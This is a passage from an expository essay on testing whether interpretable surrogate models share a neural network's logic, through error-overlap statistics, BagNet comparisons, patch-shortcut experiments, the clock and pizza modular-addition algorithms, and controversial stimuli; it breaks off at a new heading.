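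Other kinds of model learned the examples in a different order. Hacohen and colleagues trained AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The correlation between its learning order and that of the neural networks was only 0.35. Giving AdaBoost features from a trained network instead of raw pixels made it far more accurate but lowered the correlation to 0.05, so its low accuracy does not explain the difference. On an artificial task with two largely overlapping clouds of points, even copies of one network learned the examples in unrelated orders.

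An image can therefore be hard for neural networks in particular, perhaps partly because they process it in similar ways. If so, the two explanations partly coincide. Because difficulty can be specific to neural networks, the error overlap among them is a poor guide to how much overlap to expect by default when the surrogate is a rule list or tree.

Meding and colleagues tested the difficulty explanation more directly. They trained variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, mostly changing one thing at a time, such as the random seed, the order of the data, the optimiser or the architecture. The variants' κ with the original network was around 0.7 whatever they changed. Replacing ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121 made no more difference than allowing small random variations in the graphics card's calculations.

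Meding and colleagues then examined eleven networks chosen to be as different as possible. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of the images, which they call "trivial", and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%, which they call "impossible". When they removed both groups and recalculated κ on the remaining 42.5%, it fell sharply, to nearly 0 for many pairs. They concluded that the uneven difficulty of ImageNet hides real differences between networks.

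The conclusion is plausible, but the fall in κ comes partly from the method. The study chose which images to remove using the answers of the same networks it then compared, which mostly removes cases where they agree. With only three networks, exactly one of the three pairs agrees on every image where the three are not unanimous, so removing the unanimous images leaves an average agreement of one third. If each network is right on half of the remaining images, the average κ is −0.33, even if the three are nearly identical. The effect is weaker with eleven networks but does not disappear. Estimating difficulty from other networks would avoid it.

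Their experiments with people independently support the difficulty explanation. Nine people viewed pairs of one trivial and one impossible image, and correctly picked the one that was harder for a network 81% of the time. In a second experiment, the networks averaged 64% accuracy on images with a clear main category and 37% on those without one. A network that names an object other than the labelled one in a crowded photograph has arguably not made a mistake, so some of this difficulty is close to a labelling problem, although outright label errors played only a minor part.

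### Overlap between language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on one leaderboard to estimate how features of a pair of models affected the chance that, when both were wrong, they gave the same answer. For a pair with average accuracy, different developers and different architectures, wrong answers matched about 40% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6.

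These additions are better evidence of something shared inside the models than the 40% is, because every pair answered the same questions. But they are small, and most of the agreement above chance was already present in pairs with no obvious connection. The researchers point out that their measure does not account for some questions being harder than others or some wrong answers being nearly right, so the 40% may mostly reflect the questions. It may also reflect training data the developers have in common, which the study could not measure.

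### A controlled test

A test of whether a surrogate shares a network's logic should start by checking the labels. People should recheck every input that either model got wrong, without knowing which model failed, and a random sample of the rest. Rechecking only the shared errors would bias the test against the surrogate, because it would remove shared errors but no others. If an image contains several objects, the name of any of them should probably count as correct.

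Next comes difficulty. A panel of other models answers the same inputs, and the researcher groups the inputs by how many of the panel got them wrong. The expected number of shared errors is then calculated within each group and added up:

κ within groups = (S − sum of E) / (M − sum of E),

where S and M are the shared errors and the average error count, as before, and E is now the number of shared errors expected by chance in each group. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the sum of E is 72.3. This equals the number of shared errors, so κ falls from 0.46 to 0, as it should for unrelated models. A surrogate that shared 100 of the 136 errors would fall from 0.69 to about 0.43.

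This correction works fully only if the panel sorts the inputs well. Suppose the panel has three models that behave like the others in the example, and an input counts as hard if at least two of them get it wrong. About a third of the hard inputs will end up in the easy group, and κ for two unrelated models will fall only to about 0.26. A larger panel would do better. The correction can also remove real evidence that the surrogate uses the same spurious cue as the network. This happens if every model on the panel relies on that cue too, because the inputs on which it misleads them will then count as hard.

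Because no correction for difficulty is perfect, the surrogate's κ also needs a floor, which is the κ between unrelated models and the same network on the same inputs. These models should be as accurate as the surrogate, since differences in accuracy limit κ, and they should be the same kind of model, given what happened with AdaBoost. They should also learn from the same data, without access to the network's outputs. If they learned from different data, the surrogate might exceed the floor just because it shares the network's training set. For a rule list, the floor could come from twenty other rule lists built from the true labels.

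The comparison also needs a reference level for the error overlap between models that are alike. These models are usually copies of the network retrained with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

The numbers in this example are invented. The standard deviations cover both the variation between models and the uncertainty from a limited number of test inputs.

| | κ with the network | Standard deviation |
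|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models (floor) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Retrained copies | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Surrogate | 0.49 | |

The surrogate's κ is nearly ten standard deviations above zero, so it would easily pass a test against chance. But it is only 0.8 standard deviations above the floor, and 4.2 below the copies. If both groups follow normal distributions, the likelihood ratio is

exp[(4.2² − 0.8²) / 2] = exp(8.5), or about 4,900.

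A κ of 0.49 is thus about 4,900 times as likely for an unrelated model as for one that resembles the network as closely as a copy does. It is strong evidence against that degree of resemblance, even though it looks like good evidence of shared logic.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The ratio depends on the far tail of the copies' distribution, which can't be estimated well from a handful of copies. If the means and standard deviations came from only five models in each group, allowing for that uncertainty would reduce the ratio to about 35. If both standard deviations were 0.10, the ratio would be about 8. A difference in accuracy between the surrogate and the network may also put the surrogate at a disadvantage. With 120 errors against the network's 100, a surrogate that copied the network as often as the retrained copies do would have a κ of about 0.64, and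 the ratio would be under 100.

The calculation also considers only two possibilities. A surrogate might have captured one of the network's cues and missed the rest, in which case its κ would fall between the floor and the κ of the copies. A κ of 0.575, halfway between them, would favour neither possibility, but it might well be the correct result for a partial explanation.

### What retrained copies can stand for

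Retrained copies show how much errors overlap when the architecture, data and training method are all the same. A surrogate that matches this overlap predicts where the network will fail about as well as a retrained copy does. This is a demanding standard for a short rule list, and a list that falls below it can still be useful.

Copies can match closely on a test and still follow different rules on inputs the test leaves out. McCoy and colleagues compared BERT runs that were copies in this sense, except that they shared most of their initial weights. The runs matched closely on ordinary sentence pairs but differed greatly on pairs designed to expose shortcuts. A surrogate that reaches the copies' level of agreement has therefore not necessarily found the rule of the network it is meant to explain.

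A faithful surrogate could in principle have a higher κ with the network than the copies do, because it can learn from the network's outputs, including errors caused by the random seed, while the copies are trained without them. A higher κ would be good evidence that the surrogate has captured something particular to this network. Measuring the surrogate's κ with each copy provides a further check. If these values are as high as its κ with the original, the surrogate has probably learned only what all the copies have in common, as Stanton and colleagues found for many of their student networks.

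Retrained copies are useful only when their agreement with the original is clearly above the floor set by an unrelated model. In the ResNet-18 experiments, retrained copies and a DenseNet-121 both had a κ of around 0.7 with the original. If DenseNet-121 is the unrelated model, no surrogate's score on those images could show that the surrogate resembles the original more closely than an unrelated model does. Researchers should therefore compare the copies with the floor before they test any surrogate, and look for more informative inputs if the two agree with the original equally often.

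For many networks, the copies will not be available. Retraining a small classifier twenty times takes little computation, but outsiders cannot retrain a commercial language model because they have neither its training data nor the computing power. They could use other models from the same developer as a rough substitute, but those models usually differ in size and training data, so they would set a lower and less certain standard than true copies.

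## A case in image recognition: BagNets and standard networks

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces an image classifier that is easier to interpret than a standard network, and argues that standard networks classify images in a partly similar way. The paper compares the models' errors and also measures how the models respond to altered images, so we can compare the two kinds of evidence.

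The BagNet model adapts an older method called bag of features. A program that sorts documents by topic can do quite well by counting how often each word occurs and ignoring word order. Similarly, a bag-of-features model counts small visual patterns in an image and ignores where they are. Before deep learning, such models reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, where top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true label is among the model's five highest-scoring classes.

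Brendel and Bethge made BagNets by replacing most of the 3 × 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters. A 3 × 3 filter combines information from neighbouring positions, so a long stack of them can draw on much of the image. A 1 × 1 filter uses only one position, so after the change each of the network's final features depends on a single small patch.

The BagNet scores every patch for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, averages each class's scores over all the patches, and ranks the classes by their averages. If half the patches in a photograph score 4 for "dog" and the rest score 0, the average is 2, wherever the dog-like patches are.

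With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each covering about 2% of the image, accuracy was 87.6%.

BagNets are interpretable in a limited sense. The model only averages patch scores, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each patch contributed to a decision. But a deep network produces those scores, using 2,048 features, and how it arrives at a particular score is as obscure as in any other network. People have to guess what raises a score by looking at the patches that score highest. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches show fingers against a greenish background, because people often hold the fish up in photographs. Patches of text count as evidence for "book jacket", so the BagNet tends to confuse book jackets with printed T-shirts.

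Brendel and Bethge trained the BagNets on ImageNet's labels, not on another network's outputs. They concluded that many ImageNet networks follow a strategy similar to the BagNets' "at least in part", and that VGG-16, a standard network with 16 layers, comes closest.

### Similar scores and similar errors

The simplest evidence is the correlation between the models' class scores before conversion to probabilities. VGG-16's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with those of the BagNet with 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel patches and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches. However, training pushes every model to give the true class a high score, so we would expect accurate models' scores to correlate even if the models worked differently. Brendel and Bethge call the correlation only a first hint.

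They also compared errors by plotting BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy on each ImageNet class against that of a standard network. They found that classes that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other, and described the distribution of errors as fairly consistent between models.

This is much weaker evidence than an image-by-image comparison, because two models can be equally accurate on a class without sharing any errors.

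Differences in difficulty between classes could produce the whole pattern. Suppose two unrelated models both get 5% of images wrong in one half of the classes and 25% in the other, and their errors are independent within each class. Their class accuracies would match apart from sampling noise. But by the earlier formula based on the variance in difficulty, their image-level κ would be only 0.01 / (0.15 × 0.85), or about 0.08.

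The plots do not correct for the agreement that class difficulty would produce by chance. Brendel and Bethge did plot VGG-11 against VGG-16, which gives some idea of how closely two similar networks match, but they did not include a comparison with a model of similar accuracy that clearly uses a different strategy.

They also showed four images that both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 misclassified. One was labelled "cleaver", but the BagNet predicted "Granny Smith", a green apple. The patches that contributed most to this prediction showed the edges of green cucumber pieces, which look like apple skin up close. In another image, large letters on a miniskirt led to the prediction "book jacket".

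These examples explain the BagNet's mistakes well. It is less clear whether VGG-16 made its mistakes for the same reasons, since the patch scores come from the BagNet. We also can't estimate from four chosen examples how often the two models share a mistake. A better test would paste the cucumber edges into other photographs and check whether VGG-16 then labeled them "Granny Smith".

### Tests that alter the images

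Moving the parts of an image around should not affect a model that ignores their arrangement. Brendel and Bethge tested this on VGG-16 with an algorithm that generates a new image with roughly the same local patterns in different places. People find many of these images very hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

They described this as a small effect, but the error rate more than doubled, from 9.9% to 20.6%. Some of the new errors may have occurred because the algorithm doesn't preserve every local pattern. The test may also be biased in the opposite direction, because the algorithm matches statistics of a network's hidden activations and so may preserve exactly the information that a VGG network uses. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, so this test can't compare them with VGG-16.

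They next test whether distant parts of an image affect the decision independently. Suppose a BagNet's score for "bicycle" falls by 2 when we cover the front wheel and by 2 when we cover the back wheel. If the wheels are far enough apart that no patch includes both, covering them together must lower the score by 4. In a network that recognises a bicycle only when it finds two wheels, covering one wheel would lower the score as much as covering both.

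Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and covered every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image, with its average colour. They measured how much the class score changed when they covered all these squares at once, and compared this with the sum of the changes when they covered them one at a time. The two quantities were strongly correlated for VGG-16, as they would be for a BagNet, once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. The correlations were weaker for deeper and more accurate networks.

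A high correlation does not establish independence. The correlation would still be perfect if covering everything at once always had half the effect of the separate changes added together. The difference between VGG-16 and the deeper networks is still informative, because their results come from the same test on the same kind of images.

The deeper networks might still rely on local features, either ones larger than a BagNet's patches or small ones combined in a more complicated way than averaging. Adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image reverses a network's answer, do not settle whether a network combines information from the whole image, because a BagNet could make the same mistake if one altered patch received an extreme score.

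The last test covered the parts of an image that mattered most to a BagNet and measured how much this reduced a standard network's confidence in its leading class. Brendel and Bethge covered 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about 13% of the image. For comparison, they used four attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Unlike the BagNets, these methods had access to the standard network's internals. The table shows the average probability remaining after covering, so a lower number means the method found more important parts. DeepLIFT was the best of the four attribution methods for every network.

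| Network | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

The BagNets did better than DeepLIFT in 11 of the 12 comparisons, even though they had no information about the networks. This suggests that BagNets and standard networks use many of the same parts of an image. But covering a dog's eyes would probably make any model that recognises dogs do worse, whether it averages independent scores or combines them in some other way. It would be useful to know how well a person could do by marking the most recognisable parts of each object.

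The table also ranks the BagNets differently than the correlations do. BagNet-33's scores were the most similar to VGG-16's, but covering the parts it chose had the least effect on VGG-16, possibly because a 33-pixel patch locates the evidence less precisely. A model's similarity to a network depends on the measure, even among three BagNets that differ only in patch size.

In both the interaction test and the covering test, VGG-16 behaved more like a BagNet than the deeper networks did. Covering the parts chosen by BagNet-17 left VGG-16 with a probability of 0.15 and ResNet-152 with 0.37, although part of this gap could come from differences in the networks' confidence before covering. The comparison of class accuracies showed no such difference, so the error plots alone would have given little reason to think that VGG-16 was a better example of the BagNet strategy than ResNet-152.

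### Errors on individual images

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, which introduced the Model-VS-Human benchmark, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) calculated κ between ResNet-50 and BagNet-9 on individual images. Brendel and Bethge did not make this comparison.

They wanted to explain why the errors of standard networks are so consistent with one another. Their hypothesis was that any sufficiently flexible network learns the same shortcuts from the same training data. They therefore predicted that ResNet-50's errors would resemble those of a vision transformer more than those of BagNet-9. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, but unlike a BagNet it lets every patch exchange information with every other. The table adds VGG-16 for comparison:

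| κ with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painting styles | Edges only | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

BagNet-9 had the lowest κ on all five sets of images. VGG-16 and the vision transformer give a rough version of the floor described in the previous section, since they learned from the same data without access to ResNet-50's outputs. BagNet-9 falls below this floor, so its errors give no reason to prefer it as an account of ResNet-50. It agreed less with ResNet-50 than the transformer did, even though its design is much closer to ResNet-50's.

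The difference is small on the cue-conflict images, which combine one object's shape with another's texture. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that BagNet-9 may have learned a rule close to ResNet-50's for these images, but they acknowledge that their hypothesis may be wrong. The difference on the edge images is uncertain because that set contained only 160 images.

BagNet-9's κ is probably low partly because its very small patches make it much less accurate than ResNet-50 on most of these images. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) makes the same point about people and networks. BagNet-33 would be a fairer test of Brendel and Bethge's claim, especially on ordinary photographs and alongside other models of similar accuracy.

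### Predicting errors in advance

If researchers look for shared errors after running both models, they can choose examples that happen to match, and some errors will match just because an image is hard. *Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) avoided much of this problem by using a BagNet to predict a network's mistakes and then testing the predictions.

The black-box model was a ResNet-50 that predicted whether a street scene contained a car. The images came from A2D2, a dataset for autonomous driving. A BagNet with 17-pixel patches was trained on the same images and labels, without using the ResNet's outputs. The ResNet was 97.5% accurate and the BagNet 97.0%.

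They then searched the test images for "patch shortcuts", which are patches whose "car" score from the BagNet was in the top 1% even though the dataset's pixel-by-pixel labels showed no car in the patch. Many came from buildings, vegetation or obstacles, and the examples include rubbish bins and a kerb. If the ResNet relied on the same cues, copying one of these patches to another part of its image should sometimes make the ResNet predict a car that wasn't there.

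Rosenzweig and colleagues copied each patch to 198 positions in turn, including its original one. Among images without a car, the share labelled "car" rose from 10% to 20% for the ResNet and from 37% to 65% for the BagNet. The ResNet's starting rate of 10% is well above its overall error rate of 2.5%, which suggests that images containing shortcuts were already difficult for it.

They also copied random patches that contained no car and had average "car" scores. Finally, they altered the shortcut patches before copying them, either by shuffling the pixels or by replacing them all with their average colour. The table shows how often each kind of patch fooled the ResNet:

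| Patch copied into the image | Mean successful positions (of 198) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut chosen by the BagNet | 20.6 | 17 |
| Random patch without a car | 11.9 | 7 |
| Shortcut with pixels shuffled or averaged | 8.0 or fewer | under 2 |

The shortcuts were about 1.7 times as effective as random patches, so the BagNet's choice of patch accounts for only about 9 of the 20.6 successful positions. The altered shortcuts had low success rates, so the pasted edges alone did not cause most of the effect. The shortcuts still failed in roughly 90% of positions. The BagNet identified some real weaknesses in the ResNet, but far from precisely.

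This is still stronger evidence than the same number of matched errors. Each altered image differs from the original only by the copied patch, so the general difficulty of the scene can't explain why the ResNet's answer changed. The method also fixed the patch and the expected wrong answer before the ResNet classified the altered image. If the ResNet didn't use the BagNet's cues, the copied patches should have produced the expected errors no more often than random patches.

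The experiment also showed that the ResNet was highly sensitive to patches in the lower part of the image, where cars usually are, and almost unaffected by patches above street level. A BagNet averages its patch scores without regard to position, so it can't count a bin as evidence of a car only when the bin is on the road. The two models therefore seem to share some cues but differ in how they use location.

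Rosenzweig and colleagues expect that training the BagNet on the ResNet's outputs would make its shortcuts transfer better. This seems likely, but the earlier results on distillation suggest the improvement might be limited.

### Local features in newer vision models

Results from more recent studies are mixed on whether image networks still depend on local features. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its original accuracy with nine pieces, each about 75 pixels across, but only 28% with 36 pieces, each about 37 pixels across.

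Shuffling the small pieces would also damage BagNet-33, even though each piece is slightly larger than the model's patches, so the second figure need not count against the BagNet account. The patches overlap, and only about 2% of them would lie entirely inside one small piece, compared with more than 40% for the large pieces. Together, the two figures suggest that the ResNet-50 used features a few dozen pixels wide and made little use of how they were arranged over longer distances. This is close to what Brendel and Bethge claimed, although the features may be larger than they proposed.

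Burgert and colleagues interpret these local features as shapes and dispute the common view that such networks rely mainly on texture. When they smoothed away texture but kept the edges, the ResNet-50 retained 80% of its accuracy. They also point out that the cue-conflict images spread texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an unfair advantage.

Training made a large difference. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy with the 36 small pieces. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%, and people kept 76%. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, so the percentages might be lower on more typical images.

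*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that a BagNet should fail. The test uses pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to look like a wolf in one image, for example, and an elephant in the other. A model gets a point only if it recognises both. Because a BagNet ignores arrangement, it should give the two images the same class scores, apart from small differences where the pieces meet, and so get at least one of them wrong. The BagNets did perform near chance, which was below 2%.

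Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models and found very large differences between some that were almost equally accurate on ImageNet:

| Vision transformer | ImageNet accuracy | Both images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP (trained to match images with text) | 75.0% | 77.8% |

SigLIP can't have been using a BagNet's rule on the 77.8% of pairs where it recognised both objects. The failures of the transformer trained on labels are harder to interpret. It may have relied on local features, or it may have had trouble because the images are generated paintings and ImageNet consists mostly of photographs.

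Another experiment makes the first explanation more plausible. Doshi and colleagues compared this transformer with DINOv2, which learned from images without labels and recognised both objects in 61.1% of pairs. They restricted one layer at a time so that each patch could receive information only from patches at most one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this greatly reduced DINOv2's score, while blocking the nearby patches instead had little effect. The transformer trained on labels depended less on distant patches. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that a transformer trained on labels mostly sharpens its representation of a local part, such as an eye, while DINOv2 adds information from the rest of the object.

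## From shared outputs to shared internal computation

In the BagNet work, covering distant parts of a photograph revealed a difference between VGG-16 and deeper networks that the plots of their errors did not show. Errors on a fixed test set don't fully determine a model's strategy, so Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. The claim that similar errors are not sufficient is easy to defend, but they are necessary only in a strict sense that rarely applies to surrogates.

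### What a matching test set leaves open

Suppose a surrogate gives the same output as a network on all 1,000 test inputs, including those the network gets wrong. If the inputs are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that the two would disagree on no more than about 0.3% of further inputs of the same kind. We can't apply this limit to other kinds of input. Even 20 yes-or-no features allow over a million possible inputs, and the test covers at most 1,000 of them.

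Eshbaugh's experiment on Californian house prices shows how the relationship between two models can change outside the usual range of data. He trained a network on the middle 80% of the income distribution and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. He then compared the two models on homes from that middle range and on homes from the two ends of the distribution. He measured fidelity by R² and error by root mean squared error, which measures how far predictions typically are from the true prices.

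| Homes | Fidelity | Surrogate's error minus network's |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | +0.128 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | −0.086 |

The surrogate's fidelity to the network, measured by R², was almost the same for ordinary and high-income homes. But its error in predicting the true prices was about 38% larger than the network's on the ordinary homes and about 9% smaller on the high-income ones. The part of the network's prediction that the surrogate leaves out brought the network closer to the true prices on ordinary homes and took it further away on high-income ones. Fidelity doesn't measure this difference because it is calculated without the true prices. Similar R² values also don't mean that the surrogate was equally close to the network in dollars, since R² depends partly on how much the network's predictions vary within each group.

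### Two ways to add on a clock face

Even testing every possible input may not reveal which algorithm a model uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which wraps around as hours do on a clock (10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock). The networks added numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59, and learned to get all 3,481 possible pairs right. With no errors to compare, κ is undefined. Yet Zhong and colleagues found two different algorithms inside the networks.

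Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. An ordinary clock face with 12 numbers is enough to show how they differ.

The "clock" algorithm adds angles. The number 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°, so their angles add up to 120°, the position of 4. To do this, the network has to multiply coordinates, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The "pizza" algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers on a clock face. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4, which also add up to 4 on a clock. The midpoint of 6 and 10, which have the same sum, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line from 2 to 8, and each other sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in. This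 requires absolute values, which treat the two ends of a line alike, but no multiplication.

If w is the angle between one number and the next, the algorithms give each candidate answer c the following scores:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle. It is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't normally change which answer scores highest. But when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, all the scores are close to zero, and a small imprecision elsewhere in the network can produce a wrong answer.

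The intact networks never gave a wrong answer, so Zhong and colleagues used more than the final answers to tell the algorithms apart. In one pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for only about 75%. Each network uses several circles with different spacings, and they also tested the networks with some of these circles removed. With three circles left, the pizza network got 91.4% right and the clock network 100%. With one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular differences between the two numbers, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

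These networks give the same answers but different scores, so they are a less pure example than quicksort and mergesort, which return exactly the same output. They are still useful because nobody designed either of the algorithms the networks learned. Which algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how freely it could use attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions.

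Other researchers dispute that the two algorithms are fundamentally different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. By the exact theorem, for example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets. According to McCracken and colleagues, each unit in a clock or pizza network responds to an approximate version of such a set that contains the answer, and the network combines the responses to find the number that fits them all. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise proposes that such networks "do not learn fundamentally different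 solutions" but reach the same one through different intermediate steps.

These accounts are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. McCracken and colleagues compare the relationship to a search procedure that two programmers implement with different data structures. Whether two models share an algorithm therefore depends on the level of detail, and anyone who claims that a surrogate shares a black-box model's algorithm should state the level. The finer description is useful if it predicts something that the coarser one does not. Here it predicts which sums a network will get wrong after some of its circles are removed.

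### Why similar models can make different errors

Two deterministic models that implement the same rule must make the same errors, so a single disagreement proves that their rules differ. But people who say that a surrogate shares a network's logic usually mean something looser, such as that both models use the same features in the same kind of procedure. Models that are similar in this way can fail on quite different inputs.

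The pizza algorithm provides an example. One of the networks used three circles, on which consecutive numbers were 17, 3 and 44 places apart. From these spacings we can calculate which pairs of numbers are nearly opposite on each circle:

| Spacing of consecutive numbers | Weakest on pairs that differ by |
|---|---|
| 17 places | 26 (or 33) |
| 3 places | 10 (or 49) |
| 44 places | 2 (or 57) |

A network that used only the circle with a spacing of 17 would tend to fail on 0 + 26, while one that used only the circle with a spacing of 44 would tend to fail on 0 + 2. Both would run the same algorithm with a different spacing. The full network avoids errors because its circles have different weak pairs and can compensate for one another.

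The same thing can happen with simple rules. Suppose a network predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and a surrogate predicts it for anyone with more than five. They disagree only about people with four or five. If 150 of 1,000 people are in that group and half are later arrested, each model is wrong about a different 75. If the models also share 50 errors on everyone else, each makes 125 errors in total, and κ is (50 − 15.6) / (125 − 15.6), or about 0.31. Both models compare the number of prior offences with a threshold, but their κ is no higher than that of the rule list in the opening example.

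A low κ can therefore mean that the surrogate uses a different procedure or that it uses the right one with the wrong settings. Retrained copies help distinguish these cases because they show how much overlap remains when only the learned settings differ. The distinction matters because refitting the surrogate can correct a threshold, but a surrogate that relies on the wrong features needs replacing.

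### Do similar errors go with similar internals?

Errors might be a good guide to internal computation in practice, even if they can't prove anything about it. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* by comparing the errors of many pairs of networks with their internal activity.

They introduced two measures of error similarity. Misclassification agreement considers only the inputs that both models get wrong, and applies Cohen's kappa to the wrong labels:

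misclassification agreement = (same wrong label − expected by chance) / (1 − expected by chance).

For example, the earlier surrogate A shared 60 errors with its network and gave the same wrong label on 45 of them, or 75%. If both models spread their wrong answers evenly over ten classes, they would match on 10% by chance, and misclassification agreement would be (0.75 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.72. The measure ignores how many errors the models share, so it should be reported with κ. It is also uninformative with two classes, because shared errors then always match, and its estimate of chance agreement doesn't account for wrong answers that most models tend to give.

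The other measure, class-level error similarity, compares how the two models distribute their wrong answers within each true class, for instance how often each calls a wolf a husky or a sheep. It averages the differences across classes, giving more weight to classes with more errors, and converts the average D into a similarity of 1 / (1 + D). This requires only each model's confusion matrix, so researchers can use it on old results even if nobody kept the answers to individual inputs.

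Xu and colleagues measured internal similarity mainly with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Roughly, CKA is high when images that produce similar activity in one network also produce similar activity in the other. They used 14 sets of distorted images from Model-VS-Human, a set of difficult photographs called ImageNet-A, and two collections of kitchen videos. Within each dataset, they ranked the pairs of networks by each error measure and by CKA, then correlated each error ranking with the CKA ranking. The medians below are calculated from their 17 coefficients for each error measure.

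| Error measure | Median correlation with CKA | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Misclassification agreement | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Class-level error similarity | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.87 |

Pairs of networks with similar errors tend to have similar internal activity. The older measure, κ, did better than misclassification agreement on 13 of the 17 datasets, but misclassification agreement was clearly better on ImageNet-A (0.73 against 0.49). Misclassification agreement did worst on a set of colour photographs that the networks classified with about 98% accuracy, so most pairs could have shared only a few errors.

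The two measures seem to capture different things. Inception's internal activity was unusual compared with that of the other convolutional networks, and misclassification agreement distinguished it from them better than κ did. κ and misclassification agreement were positively correlated within each dataset, but when Xu and colleagues pooled the datasets, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.23 for the distorted images). Values from different datasets therefore shouldn't be compared.

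Xu and colleagues conclude that, under a broad range of conditions, similar behaviour is strong evidence of similar representations. That seems somewhat too strong for individual pairs of networks. Two ResNets have similar designs and learned from the same images, which would make both their errors and their internal activity similar. A fairer test would be whether the correlation remains among pairs that are equally closely related and equally accurate. The study also compared internal activity only between networks, and a rule list has no hidden layers to apply CKA to.

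Similar internal activity doesn't establish a shared algorithm either. Clock and pizza networks use different algorithms, but both place numbers around circles, so they would look much the same if we compared only that stage.

### Inputs on which rival explanations disagree

The simplest way to improve on an ordinary test set is to choose better inputs. Suppose two surrogates each match a two-class network on 98% of 1,000 inputs. They can disagree with each other on at most 40 of those inputs, and because their fidelity is equal, each matches the network on half of the inputs where they disagree. The test set therefore gives no reason to prefer either one. Choosing between them requires new inputs on which they disagree.

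*Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes this for networks that are meant to model human vision. A computer generates images that two candidate networks classify differently, and people then say what they see. A person can't agree with both networks, so each answer counts against at least one. With surrogates, the black-box network replaces the human viewers. In the example with prior offences, the useful inputs are people with four or five offences, and testing a few of them would show whether the network's threshold is closer to three or to five.

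This test requires only giving the network new inputs and reading its answers. The correct answers don't need to be known, so wrong labels aren't a problem and the inputs can be generated. The difficulty of the inputs also matters less, because the rival surrogates predict different answers to the same input. An adversarial example may fool both models in the same way, in which case it can't distinguish them.

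The winner is only better than its rival, and both may be poor matches for the network. With many classes, the network may agree with neither. Generated inputs may also be so strange that the network's response to them is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary ones. And if two algorithms give the same answer to every input, as clock and pizza networks do, there are no controversial inputs.

### Comparing attributions

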